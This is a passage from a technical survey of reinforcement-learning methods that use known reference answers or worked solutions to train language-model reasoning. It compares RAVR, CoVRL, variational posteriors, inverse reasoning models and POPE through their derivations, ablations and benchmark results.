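GRPO optimises the first part, using a group of answer-prompted traces. RAVR also trains on unaided attempts to raise the log of their average utility. It divides the reference answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer so that long answers don't score lower. The clip and the weights mean that the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log μ, so the variational argument motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

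The counting problem shows how the improvement score ranks traces. The average log s over unaided traces is −4.10, which corresponds to a utility of 0.017.

| Trace | Utility s | Improvement score R |
|---|---|---|
| A: sound but rare | 0.90 | 3.99 |
| B: usual wrong approach | 0.01 | 0 |
| C: lucky guess | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| D: bare assertion | 1.00 | 4.10 |

The score rules out the usual wrong approach, but the guess still scores almost half as high as the sound trace. The baseline of 0.017 is also lower than the model's actual chance of success, 0.038, because it averages logarithms, and many poor traces lower that average. A trace with a utility of 0.03 would therefore count as an improvement even though it is worse than average.

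Using the logarithm of the right answer's probability gives RAVR a usable signal on very hard questions. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the logarithm as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, but adds only 0.0009 to the raw probability, which VeriFree uses. However, RAVR may also train the model to imitate an explanation after which it would still answer wrongly 999 times in 1,000.

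### What each part prevents

The KL term changes the model's behaviour under both prompts. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 under the answer prompt and 0.2 under the unaided prompt. RAVR estimates the divergence at that token as r − log r − 1, where r = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the estimate is about 0.64. Reducing this estimate raises the token's log-probability under the unaided prompt and lowers it by the same amount under the answer prompt. The unaided model learns from the explanations, and the explanations become more like what it would write.

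The baseline matters because scores are clipped at zero. Without the clip, it would shift every score in a group by the same amount, and GRPO would cancel the shift by subtracting the group's mean reward. With the clip, every explanation worse than the baseline scores zero. If the whole group is worse than the baseline, no explanation is rewarded for being the least bad, and none contributes to the KL term.

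When asked to explain an answer, a model tends to write a short, direct argument, whereas its unaided reasoning explores and backtracks. RAVR's think-aloud prompt therefore asks for a first-person monologue that reads like a first encounter with the problem, with intermediate steps, checks and corrections where needed. The prompt forbids mentioning the reference answer or hinting at having seen it. It also forbids just restating the answer, which matters because a bare assertion would get the highest improvement score. The answer can still shape the argument even when these phrases are banned.

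Lin and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

| Part of RAVR | What it is meant to prevent | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for useful explanations | Learning from mediocre explanations | Worse than GRPO on both training sets |
| Unaided baseline | Rewarding the least bad explanation | Training drifted towards such explanations |
| KL term | Explanations and unaided reasoning growing apart | Slight gains on the maths training set |
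| Improvement weight on the KL term | Imitating explanations that add nothing | Similar best accuracy, but less steady training |
| The words "The answer is" before the reference answer | Misjudging a trace because the answer follows it awkwardly | Less stable early training and slower convergence |
| Think-aloud instructions | A mismatch in style between the two prompts | Often unstable training |
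| Training on unaided attempts | Skill that depends on seeing the answer | Worse results, especially in maths |

The result for the KL term is the most surprising, because the explanations influence the unaided model directly through this term. Lin and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer to a maths problem does little beyond helping the model spot errors and avoid overthinking, so its reasoning is already similar with and without the answer. If so, RAVR's gains in maths must come from something else. Since both prompts share the same weights, practice at explaining answers may improve unaided reasoning without explicit imitation.

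### Results with Qwen3-1.7B

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on CrossThink-QA and, separately, on 5,000 difficult maths problems from the DeepMath dataset. One of their baselines was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out questions on which every attempt gets the same reward. They tested on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro and four maths benchmarks.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA-Diamond, trained on CrossThink-QA | All six tests, trained on CrossThink-QA | All six tests, trained on DeepMath |
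|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.46% | 37.21% | 37.21% |
| GRPO | 34.97% | 43.46% | 43.32% |
| DAPO | 35.35% | 42.44% | 44.26% |
| VeriFree | 28.60% | 40.71% | 41.55% |
| RLPR | 30.93% | 41.94% | 41.97% |
| RAVR | 40.91% | 44.75% | 45.02% |

RAVR had the highest average in both cases, but it led the next-best method by only 1.3 points with CrossThink-QA and 0.8 points with DeepMath. With CrossThink-QA, most of the lead came from GPQA-Diamond. Without that test, RAVR's average was less than half a point above GRPO's. With DeepMath, DAPO scored slightly higher than RAVR on GPQA-Diamond (34.84% versus 34.60%).

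The GPQA-Diamond scores may also reflect more than better reasoning. The questions have four options, so the untrained model's 21.46% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before answering, or gave its answer in an unexpected form. Training it to finish sooner would then raise its score even if its reasoning stayed the same.

The change in style is consistent with this. The RAVR model wrote "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the model trained by GRPO. It also wrote "recall" more often on knowledge questions, and "alternatively" and "I need" more often in maths. Lin and colleagues interpret the fall in "wait" as less hesitation, and note that a model that has seen the answer tends to stop reasoning once it reaches it. But a model that hasn't seen the answer sometimes needs to pause and check, and we can't tell useful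 checks from wasted ones by counting words.

VeriFree and RLPR did worse than GRPO in this comparison, so the finer reward alone doesn't explain RAVR's lead. Some of the gap may come from the settings, because Lin and colleagues ran VeriFree and RLPR with the defaults in each method's official code, while RAVR, GRPO and DAPO shared a learning rate and group size.

A comparison of group sizes gives better evidence that the answer helps with sampling. GRPO improved on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro as its group grew from 8 to 24 attempts, and RAVR with a group of 8 matched or beat GRPO with 24. The difference in group size overstates any saving in computation, because RAVR also needs unaided traces for its baseline and generates private reasoning before each explanation.

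During training, the divergence between the two prompts first fluctuated and then fell, while unaided traces became more useful. Answer-prompted traces kept a steady advantage, so the model could keep learning from them. None of these results isolates questions that the model never solved before training, though ExPO's results on level-5 maths problems come closer to doing so.

### CoVRL: sampling with and without the answer

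A model trained mainly on answer-prompted traces may get too little practice reasoning from the question alone. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, which introduces CoVRL, links this risk to the direction of the KL term. KL(q ‖ prior) discourages answer-prompted traces that the unaided model would rarely write, but it doesn't make them cover everything the unaided model is likely to write. RAVR addresses this by training separately on unaided traces, while CoVRL combines both kinds of trace in a single objective.

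CoVRL defines a composite distribution that gives equal weight to the two prompts at every token:

p′(token) = ½ · (probability under the unaided prompt) + ½ · (probability under the answer prompt)

CoVRL picks one of the two prompts at random for each training example and has the model write the whole trace under it, because sampling from p′ directly would mean running both prompts for every new token. It then weights each token by the ratio of its probability under p′ to its probability under the chosen prompt. CoVRL's answer prompt is simpler than RAVR's. It puts the answer first and asks for comprehensive reasoning afterwards, and it doesn't tell the model to pretend that the answer is unknown.

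Take again a token with a probability of 0.2 without the answer and 0.8 with it, so that p′ is 0.5. The token gets a weight of 2.5 if it comes from an unaided trace and 0.625 if it comes from an answer-prompted one. In either case, the reward updates the model under both prompts, with 20% of the credit going to the unaided prompt and 80% to the answer prompt. (As written, the algorithm also clips weights above 1.3, so if the unaided trace has a positive advantage, this token contributes no gradient from the reward.)

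By the same formula, if the token's unaided probability were 0.001, the unaided prompt would get about 0.1% of the credit. The reward alone therefore teaches the unaided model very little about steps it almost never writes. The model learns these mainly from the KL term, which pulls the prior towards p′. When CoVRL reduced the weight of this term to 0.1, average accuracy fell to 27.4%, well below the untrained model's 37.8%. The two distributions drifted apart, which made training unstable.

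The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer. CoVRL also trains the model to give that answer, but only after traces that follow the required format and score above average. This avoids most of the problem with the seven apples.

### CoVRL's results and a second test of RAVR

The CoVRL paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions with each of six methods, using the same settings, and tested it on nine benchmarks.

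| Method | Traces sampled during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 37.8% |
| LaTRO | Unaided | 44.7% |
| JLB | Unaided | 46.5% |
| VeriFree | Unaided | 47.1% |
| RAVR | Answer-prompted | 47.8% |
| RLPR | Unaided | 47.9% |
| CoVRL | Both | 50.2% |

CoVRL beat RLPR by 2.3 points on average, with its largest leads on the maths tests MATH-500 and AQuA. It scored 30.4% on GPQA, slightly below JLB, RLPR and LaTRO.

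RAVR's advantage over RLPR disappeared in this comparison. This may be because answer-prompted traces matter less for a larger model, or because shared settings removed an unfair advantage. But CoVRL's formula for RAVR differs from the original. It omits the separate training on unaided attempts, and it multiplies the KL divergence by the gradient of the improvement score instead of using the score as a weight on the KL term. If the code followed that formula, the comparison tested a different method from the original RAVR.

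The scores also depend heavily on how each team graded answers. In the CoVRL paper, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.7% on MATH-500 before training and 61.2% after RLPR training. In the RLPR paper, it scored 63.0% and 78.0%. The RLPR team used language models for much of its grading because it had found errors in rule-based scoring, while the CoVRL team used a program. Part of CoVRL's 12.4-point gain over the untrained model may therefore come from learning to write answers the program could read, though this matters less when comparing trained models with one another.

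An even split between answer-prompted and unaided traces worked best, and using the answer prompt 90% of the time worked better than using it 10% of the time. With mostly unaided traces, responses became shorter, which CoVRL attributes to the difficulty of improving the reward. The exact form of the reward mattered much less. Overall scores stayed between 49.7% and 50.6% whether the reward used probabilities or their logarithms, averaged or summed over the answer's tokens. RLPR's sharp drop with whole-answer likelihood therefore seems to come from multiplying raw probabilities, since their logarithms don't change as abruptly.

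CoVRL also improved larger models, raising Qwen2.5-14B from 40.5% to 54.5% and the base version of Qwen3-14B from 52.7% to 58.1%. The gains were smaller for models that had already gone through reasoning training, at 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Nearly three-quarters of the 8B model's gain came from two of the nine tests, GPQA and SAT-Math. The evaluation allowed only 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning-trained model, so the model may have learned to finish within the limit. Each training step took 36.1 seconds, compared with 30.3 for GRPO. The gap is not larger because both methods spend most of their time generating traces.

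To check reasoning quality, CoVRL used three language models to rate traces for 100 MMLU-Pro questions before and after training. On a five-point scale, ratings for avoiding logical errors rose by 0.10 to 0.19 points, and ratings for how much each step helped rose by 0.15 to 0.37. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, these modest gains could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the answer-prompted traces.

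## Training a second model to reason back from the answer

RAVR uses one set of weights to reason with and without the answer. The alternative is to train a separate model whose only task is to write reasoning that leads to a known answer. The TRICE paper tried this in 2023, with poor results. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou et al.) and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) later had more success.

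In both, the second model learns from questions for which good reasoning already exists, then writes reasoning for questions that lack it. If the skill carries over, training can use a hard question even when the unaided model has never produced a correct attempt at it.

### Weighing several traces at once

The ELBO averages over single traces. Zhou and colleagues draw K traces from the posterior q for each question, and average their importance ratios before taking the logarithm:

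ELBO_K = average of log [ (ρ_1 + … + ρ_K) / K ], where ρ_k = π(z_k|x) s(z_k) / q(z_k)

With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. The bound never falls as K grows, and it never exceeds log μ. A useless trace greatly lowers a single-trace bound because the logarithm of a tiny number is very negative, but it has much less effect in an average of several traces. In the version of the counting problem where the model sees the answer and writes bare assertions half the time, the bound rises from −4.55 with one trace to −4.02 with two, while log μ is −3.28.

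The gradient of this bound is a weighted form of fine-tuning:

∇ELBO_K = average of Σ_k (ρ_k / Σ_j ρ_j) · ∇ log π(z_k,y\*|x)

The model imitates all K traces, weighting each by its share of the total importance. STaR leaves out these weights. Because each trace's importance is divided by the total, we don't need to know μ.

For long traces, though, the exact weights are useless, because the ratio π/q is a product with one factor per token. If two traces each have 5,000 tokens, and the unaided model's probability per token is 1% below the posterior's in one and 2% below in the other, the ratios are about 10⁻²² and 10⁻⁴⁴. The first trace then gets practically all the weight unless it almost never leads to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean per token, (π/q)^(1/length), which gives 0.99 and 0.98. They multiply this by an estimate of s(z). To get the estimate,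 the model writes eight answers after the trace and a program counts the correct ones. One more correct answer out of eight then changes the weight far more than the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 does.

They accept that this biases the weights, and in the counting problem the bias is large. Suppose a bare assertion has 10 tokens and every other trace has 200. The geometric-mean weights then raise the sound trace from 30% to 48%, but leave bare assertions at 49%, when the exact weights would reduce them to 3%. They also cut lucky guesses to 3%, when the exact weights would raise them to 53%. The approximation is therefore much better than the exact weights at removing guesses, but it does little to remove bare assertions, so the posterior must avoid generating them.

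Counting correct answers also replaces the likelihood that VeriFree uses. The likelihood avoids sampling noise only when a single string is correct. When a question has many acceptable answers, the likelihood method has to pick one at random and scale up its probability, which can be very noisy. With ten acceptable forms and a true utility of 0.5, the worst-case variance is 2.25 for the likelihood and 0.25 for a single sampled answer. In a test with 1,000 training questions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the maths average was 45.4% with counted answers and 43.0% with the raw likelihood. The geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which needs no checker, also reached 45.4%.

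### Keeping the posterior from copying the answer

The obvious way to train q is to raise the same bound, which minimises the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ exact posterior). Pilot runs gave unexpected results, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to q's difficulty in using the answer without taking shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the trace.

Length helps explain why, because reverse KL sums a penalty over every token. A 5,000-token trace in which each token is 2% less likely without the answer gets a total penalty of about 100, while the bare assertion in the counting problem gets about 6. Real reasoning is long, so a short trace that leaks the answer can get a smaller penalty, even though the bare assertion scored worst of the four traces in the example. Reverse KL also trains q only on its own samples, so once q has collapsed, it rarely produces anything better to learn from.

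Forward KL takes its examples from the unaided model instead:

1. The unaided model writes M traces from the question alone.
2. Each trace gets a weight of s(z), divided by the sum over the M traces.
3. The posterior, with the answer in its prompt, learns to write those traces in proportion to their weights.

The unaided model isn't given the answer and so can't copy it, which means the posterior learns to imitate reasoning that a model could produce without the answer.

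But if all M traces fail, every weight is zero and the posterior learns nothing from that question. Training the posterior therefore faces the same sampling barrier, and the method depends on the posterior applying what it learns from solved questions to unsolved ones. Zhou and colleagues trained the posterior on 15,710 questions and used it to write traces for 1,000 others. A model trained on those traces averaged 45.7% in maths, compared with 45.4% when the posterior had also trained on the 1,000 questions. The skill clearly carries over to new questions, but the experiment didn't separate out the ones that the unaided model fails.

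### How much each question counts

The same framework exposes a bias in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a right-or-wrong reward, the part of the gradient that changes the traces is

Σ_z π(z|x) s(z) ∇ log π(z|x) = μ · Σ_z π(z|x,y\*) ∇ log π(z|x) = −μ · ∇KL(exact posterior ‖ prior)

where the posterior stays fixed while the prior moves. The first step is Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning therefore pulls the model towards the exact posterior on every question, but with a strength of μ. Rejection sampling that trains on every correct attempt has the same weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(μ(1 − μ)), which changes the weight to √(μ/(1 − μ)). Maximising log μ gives every question a weight of 1.

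Take a hard question with μ = 0.01 and an easy one with μ = 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights them 0.01 and 0.9, a ratio of 90. GRPO weights them 0.10 and 3, a ratio of 30. Zhou and colleagues conclude that both methods favor easy questions. (The weights in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* look different because they multiply the gradient of μ, but the two sets agree once one accounts for the extra factor of μ.)

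These weights exaggerate the bias because the gradient they multiply shrinks as a question gets easier. When μ is close to 1, nearly every trace is correct, so the posterior barely differs from the prior. Let Δ be the average of ∇ log π over correct traces minus its average over wrong ones. The average over all traces is zero, so the average over correct traces is (1 − μ)Δ. Multiplying this by a question's weight gives the size of its update.

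| Objective | Weight at μ = 0.01 | Weight at μ = 0.9 | Update at μ = 0.01 | Update at μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 Δ | 0.09 Δ |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 Δ | 0.30 Δ |
| Log-probability of the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 Δ | 0.10 Δ |

If Δ is about as large for both questions, the easy one's update under GRPO is three times the hard one's, rather than thirty times. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a single group of attempts: the update is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the Δ measured within that group. GRPO therefore learns most from questions that the model gets right half the time, and a question at μ = 0.99 gets no larger an update than one at μ = 0.01.

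Small groups shift the weight back towards easy questions. At μ = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so produce no update. Averaged over all groups of eight, the easy question's update is about eight times the hard one's. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model solves 5% of the time needs 69 attempts per group to get 95% of the update it would get from a very large group, while a question the model solves half the time needs 11.

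A reward for correct formatting can further distract training from hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns another 0.1, and the model uses the right format in half its attempts at the question with μ = 0.01. By the same arithmetic, the pull towards the format is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, compared with 0.01 towards correct answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing each reward by its own success rate, which evens out the weights.

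For rejection sampling, the weight depends on the version used. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) analyse one that averages over each question's correct attempts, as the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does. With M attempts, the weight becomes 1 − (1 − μ)^M, the chance of at least one success. For eight attempts, this is 0.08 on the hard question and practically 1 on the easy one. Sampling until a fixed number of attempts succeed makes the weight exactly 1, but at μ = 0.01 each success takes a hundred attempts on average.

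The logarithm, GRPO's objective and plain accuracy all have the same optimum, since a flexible enough model maximises each by answering everything correctly. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer either of the first two to accuracy. But training usually stops well before the optimum, so the choice can still matter. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen3 models trained with weights closer to the logarithm's found at least one correct answer on more of their training questions than models trained with GRPO, and the gap persisted as training went on. A small model trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs learned more slowly at first with these weights than with the alternatives, but did better after about 30 epochs.

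### Results with a written solution as the hint

Zhou and colleagues simplified the algorithm in their experiments. They started with 16,710 maths and coding problems, each with a long trace by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, both much stronger at reasoning than most of the models they trained. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on this set as the initial reasoner, and separately fine-tuned another copy as the posterior. The posterior then generated eight traces per question. In the main experiments, they kept only the trace with the highest weight, added it to the original data, and trained the final model on the mixture. They did this once, although the algorithm allows for many rounds.

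The reasoning therefore came from more than the known answers. If the posterior learned from the traces already in the dataset, it approximates how DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ reach an answer more closely than how the small model does.

The hint also contained much more than the final answer. In the published example, the question is which figure is the same as an equiangular parallelogram. The hint defines each of the five options, explains why four of them fail, and concludes that the answer is a rectangle. The posterior then goes through the same options at greater length and more hesitantly, with remarks like "let me check the other options". It had to turn a finished solution into exploratory reasoning, which is easier than finding the reasoning behind a bare number.

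| Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy | Maths | Coding, science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.38% | 18.26% |
| Original traces only | 51.35% | 40.40% |
| With extra traces written without the hint | 48.18% | 37.80% |
| With extra traces written with the hint | 55.72% | 46.12% |

The second row is ordinary distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one's traces. The full method beat it by 4.4 points in maths and 5.7 elsewhere. The full method also trained on twice as many examples, but the version without the hint appears to have done the same and still did worse than distillation, so more data alone can't explain the gain. In that version, the initial reasoner wrote the extra traces itself, and they were probably worse than the DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ traces already in the set.

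Scores on medium-difficulty coding problems improved most, from 19.5% to 33.7%, while scores on graduate-level science questions hardly changed. In maths, the lead over distillation was 4.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A stronger competitor at 32B was Reinforcement Learning Teachers, which trains a teacher to explain known solutions. Zhou and colleagues show that its reward is close to the reverse KL they had abandoned. This method came within 1.6 points of their best maths average at both 7B and 32B, so reverse KL can evidently work with a suitable reward.

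The shortcuts in the main experiments probably reduced accuracy somewhat. In the tests with 1,000 questions, training on all eight weighted traces averaged 45.4% in maths, compared with 44.5% for training on the best single trace mixed with the original data. Sampling more traces, up to 32 per question, also tended to help.

### An inverse model that ignored the answer

Korman used no stronger model. The experiments began with Qwen3-0.6B, trained with GRPO until it stopped improving. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The second model, which Korman calls an inverse model, was a copy of the first with a small number of added weights. It learned to write the first model's trace from only the question and the answer.

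At first, the inverse model trained only on attempts that had ended correctly. Such attempts are samples from the exact posterior, so this is essentially the forward-KL training that Zhou's group chose to prevent copying. The inverse model instead tended to ignore the answer, and some of its traces led to wrong answers. Korman thinks this is probably because traces are much longer than answers. Most tokens in a trace can be predicted from the question and the text so far, so a model that ignores the answer does worse only at the few steps where the answer would have settled the choice, and these steps hardly affect the average loss. A model would be less likely to ignore a hint as long as a full written solution, which may be why Zhou's posterior did not have the same problem.

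The solution was to show the inverse model failures as well. The first model made 32 attempts at each question, and Korman kept the groups that contained both right and wrong answers. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token that the inverse model gives to the correct and the incorrect attempts, the extra loss is

max(0, 1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋))

The penalty disappears once a token in a correct trace is, on average, about 2.7 times as probable as a token in a wrong one. The exact posterior would also give failed traces almost no probability, so the penalty moves the inverse model toward it. But the penalty doesn't force the inverse model to use the answer. Wrong attempts at Countdown are often long, because the model tries one idea after another, so the inverse model could reduce the penalty just by making long traces less probable.

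To test whether the traces were usable, Korman gave the first model the question and the inverse model's trace, without the known answer. A trace passed only if the first model's most probable answer was right, a test called forward consistency. STaR's check on hinted traces is weaker, and ExPO has no such check.

Korman points out that a trace that simply states the answer would pass the filter. The filter also has no equivalent of the ratio π/q, so it doesn't favor traces that the unaided model might have written. Training the inverse model on unaided reasoning is the main protection against traces that simply state the answer.

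On hard Countdown questions, which the first model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, a single trace from the inverse model led to the right answer 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the first model's attempts.

### Traces for problems the model never solved

The main test used 40,000 Countdown problems that the inverse model had not trained on. The first model made 32 attempts at each, and the inverse model wrote one trace. On 17% of the problems, all 32 attempts failed, so rejection sampling had no trace to use. The inverse model's trace passed the filter for 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 problems. The first model might have solved some of these with more attempts.

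One of these problems was to make 244 from 75, 7, 7 and 4. In its shortest attempt, the first model multiplied 75 by 4 to get 300, then subtracted 56, which it made from three sevens though only two were available. Given the answer, 4 × ((75 − 7) − 7), the inverse model divided 244 by 4 to get 61, then found that 61 is 75 minus two sevens. After training, the first model solved the problem the same way without the answer. It had trained on this problem, but it subtracted the sevens one at a time, while the training trace added them together before subtracting.

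Korman then fine-tuned the first model on different mixtures of inverse-model traces and its own correct attempts, and tested it on held-out problems.

| Hard Countdown problems | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8% | 38% | 64% |
| Own correct attempts only (rejection sampling) | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| Continued GRPO on the new problems | 23% | 59% | 79% |
| Half inverse-model traces | 18% | 63% | 87% |
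| Inverse-model traces only | 19% | 62% | 85% |

The rise from 8% may overstate the improvement. If the same attempts were used to select the hard problems and to calculate the starting score, some problems were included only because the first model was unlucky, and any new set of attempts would score higher on them. Rejection sampling is a fairer comparison, and the inverse model's traces beat it by 5 to 6 points at pass@1 and 10 to 12 at pass@32.

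Continued GRPO did even better with a single attempt but fell behind with eight or more. Korman's explanation is that GRPO makes the model more reliably produce solutions it already finds, while the inverse model's traces add solutions that it then finds only occasionally. Across all the test problems, including easy ones, pass@1 stayed close to the starting model's 58% with every method, and rejection sampling scored highest, at 61%.

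GRPO also needed more than twice the training that produced the first model, and it had to generate new attempts at every step. Fine-tuning on inverse-model traces uses a fixed dataset, so Korman could generate it once and reuse it for ten runs. Generating the dataset takes a second model and 32 attempts per problem, but the inverse model needed no retraining for the new problems.

### Why a single number helped less

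On GSM8K, Korman trained and distilled the inverse model on the same questions and tested the result on the standard test set. The gains over rejection sampling were small. Pass@1 on hard questions rose from 7% to 15% with inverse-model traces alone and to 13% with rejection sampling. At pass@32, the best mixture reached 65%, versus 62% for rejection sampling. Accuracy on all questions fell from 82% to 76% when the model trained only on inverse-model traces.

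Even when given the answer, the inverse model often failed on hard word problems. A single trace led to the right answer 15% of the time, a third of its rate on Countdown. Korman's main explanation is that a Countdown answer is a whole expression, which shows which numbers to combine and how. The inverse model only has to find an order in which someone might have thought of the steps. The answer to a word problem is just a number. STaR's hints had the same problem on GSM8K. Of the three kinds of hint in these experiments, a written solution reveals the most working, an expression reveals less, and a number reveals the least and was the least useful.

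A numerical answer can still rule out a particular mistake. In one test question, firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in the first three hours, and the model has to find how many hours they need in total. The first model answered 6, the number of hours remaining, in all 32 attempts. When told the answer was 9, the inverse model calculated the wrong hourly rate, corrected itself, arrived at 6, and then added the three hours already worked. Only one in eight of its traces passed the filter. The retrained model answered 9 without help, although it had never trained on this question.

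Two other things probably limited the improvement on GSM8K. The starting model already solved 94% of the test questions within 32 attempts, which left little to gain. Korman also trained the inverse model for 25,000 steps on both tasks, a number chosen based on its progress on Countdown. At 32 questions per step, that is about 20 passes through the Countdown training set but more than 100 through GSM8K's, so the inverse model may have overfitted on GSM8K.

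### Checking answers with the inverse model

Because the inverse model is separate, it can also help after training, when the right answer is unknown. The first model generates several attempts at a question. Given the question and an attempt's answer, the inverse model calculates how probable that attempt's reasoning is, averaged per token. The attempt with the highest score is chosen. There is reason to expect the score to track correctness, because the inverse model was trained to separate correct attempts from wrong ones.

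Korman tested this on questions for which 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, the inverse model picked a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote and 86.9% for choosing the shortest trace. A version that stopped at the first attempt that scored above a set threshold reached 76.7% after about two attempts, better than a majority vote over all 32.

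On 472 GSM8K questions, the inverse model scored 76.5% and the majority vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The inverse model did better when most of the attempts were wrong, finding a right answer 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the vote. But it did worse when most were right, choosing wrongly in 7% of cases, while the vote almost never failed.

The Countdown result is more impressive but less useful in practice, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression uses the right numbers and equals the target. A learned checker would be more valuable for word problems, which have no such test. But on those problems it helps mainly when the majority answer is wrong, and a user can't know in advance when that is the case.

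## POPE, ReGFT and ARG: guiding attempts with a worked solution

Many training sets include full solutions as well as final answers. Competition problems often come with a solution written by a person, and a stronger model can sometimes write one when no person has. These reference solutions show the working, which the numerical hints for word problems in STaR and in Korman's experiments left out.

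Three methods from 2026 reveal part of a reference solution and let the model solve the rest. POPE (January) puts the opening of the solution in the prompt during reinforcement learning (RL). ReGFT (March, later presented at the ICML conference) uses partial solutions to collect correct traces for fine-tuning before RL starts. ARG (October) has the model continue from the opening and derives mathematically how much to reveal.

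### Why imitating the solution often fails

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model on the solutions themselves. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 hard problems. The model had failed each problem in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Fine-tuning on full solutions raised its accuracy on these same problems from 0.6% to only 2.0%, and lowered its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%. RL on the hard problems, without any solutions, reached 13.6% and 49.6%. (The paper describes this baseline as fine-tuning followed by RL, but also treats RL after fine-tuning as a further experiment, so the 2.0% may come from fine-tuning alone.)

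Part of the problem is that published solutions are concise and omit the false starts and checks that a reasoning model relies on. An earlier version of the POPE paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes such solutions as extremely hard to learn from. Qu and colleagues found no good point at which to stop fine-tuning. After many passes, the model memorized the solutions and its output varied too little for RL to explore. If they stopped early, it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model fine-tuned directly on human solutions still lagged after RL.

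But conciseness can't be the whole explanation. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, itself a reasoning model. Whenever all eight attempts at a question failed, they replaced one with the reference solution and updated the model with GRPO. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached a pass@12 of 56.7% on five sets of competition problems. It reached 64.0% with GRPO alone, which learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails.

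Imitating expert solutions sometimes helps. In ExPO's tests, GRPO with expert solutions beat GRPO alone. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions raised Qwen3-8B's pass@12 from 41.3% to 65.3%, slightly above GRPO's 62.7%. However, the fine-tuned model was less reliable, with only 23.7% of its individual responses correct, compared with 34.8% for GRPO.

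### What ordinary exploration methods achieve

Qu and colleagues first tested whether standard ways of encouraging exploration would be enough without worked solutions. Their baseline was GRPO on the hard problems alone.

They first added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to the baseline's. Entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down, so the model's choices became increasingly random.

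Qu and colleagues next loosened GRPO's clip so that the model could learn more from a rare success, but this didn't make more problems solvable either, and entropy again increased. They think that a single update is too small to make a rare trace likely but large enough to lower the probability of the model's usual choices. Much of the extra probability goes to words like "Wait" and "maybe", which can be followed by many continuations.

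They also optimized pass@k directly, which rewards a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. Larger values of k made both pass@8 and average accuracy worse. In their formula, with n attempts, c of them correct, a correct attempt gets a reward of k/n. A wrong one gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a success. If one of eight attempts succeeds and k is 4, the success gets 0.5 and each failure gets about 0.21. If k is 8, they all get 1, so subtracting the group mean leaves no signal. If all eight fail, every reward is zero for any k.

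Finally, they mixed in 256 easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time. Accuracy on the hard problems was then about 40% lower than after training on hard problems alone. With a thousand easy problems, it was more than 80% lower. Adding easier examples had made training succeed on the star graphs, but those examples exercised the same skill as the hard ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to ray interference, in which RL keeps improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of progress elsewhere. To isolate the effect, they trained on one hard problem and one easy one. A closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed it substantially. Some of the decline in the larger mixtures may simply come from fewer attempts at each hard problem. If every run had the same number of training steps, adding a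 thousand easy problems would have cut those attempts to about a fifth.

### POPE: starting from part of a solution

POPE stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration. "Privileged" information is information that the model has only during training, and "on-policy" means that the model writes every attempt it learns from. The method works as follows:

1. For each hard problem, the developers cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points. They choose the shortest opening, or prefix, from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
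2. The guided version of the problem contains the question, the prefix, and an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.
3. GRPO trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems, with eight attempts at each.
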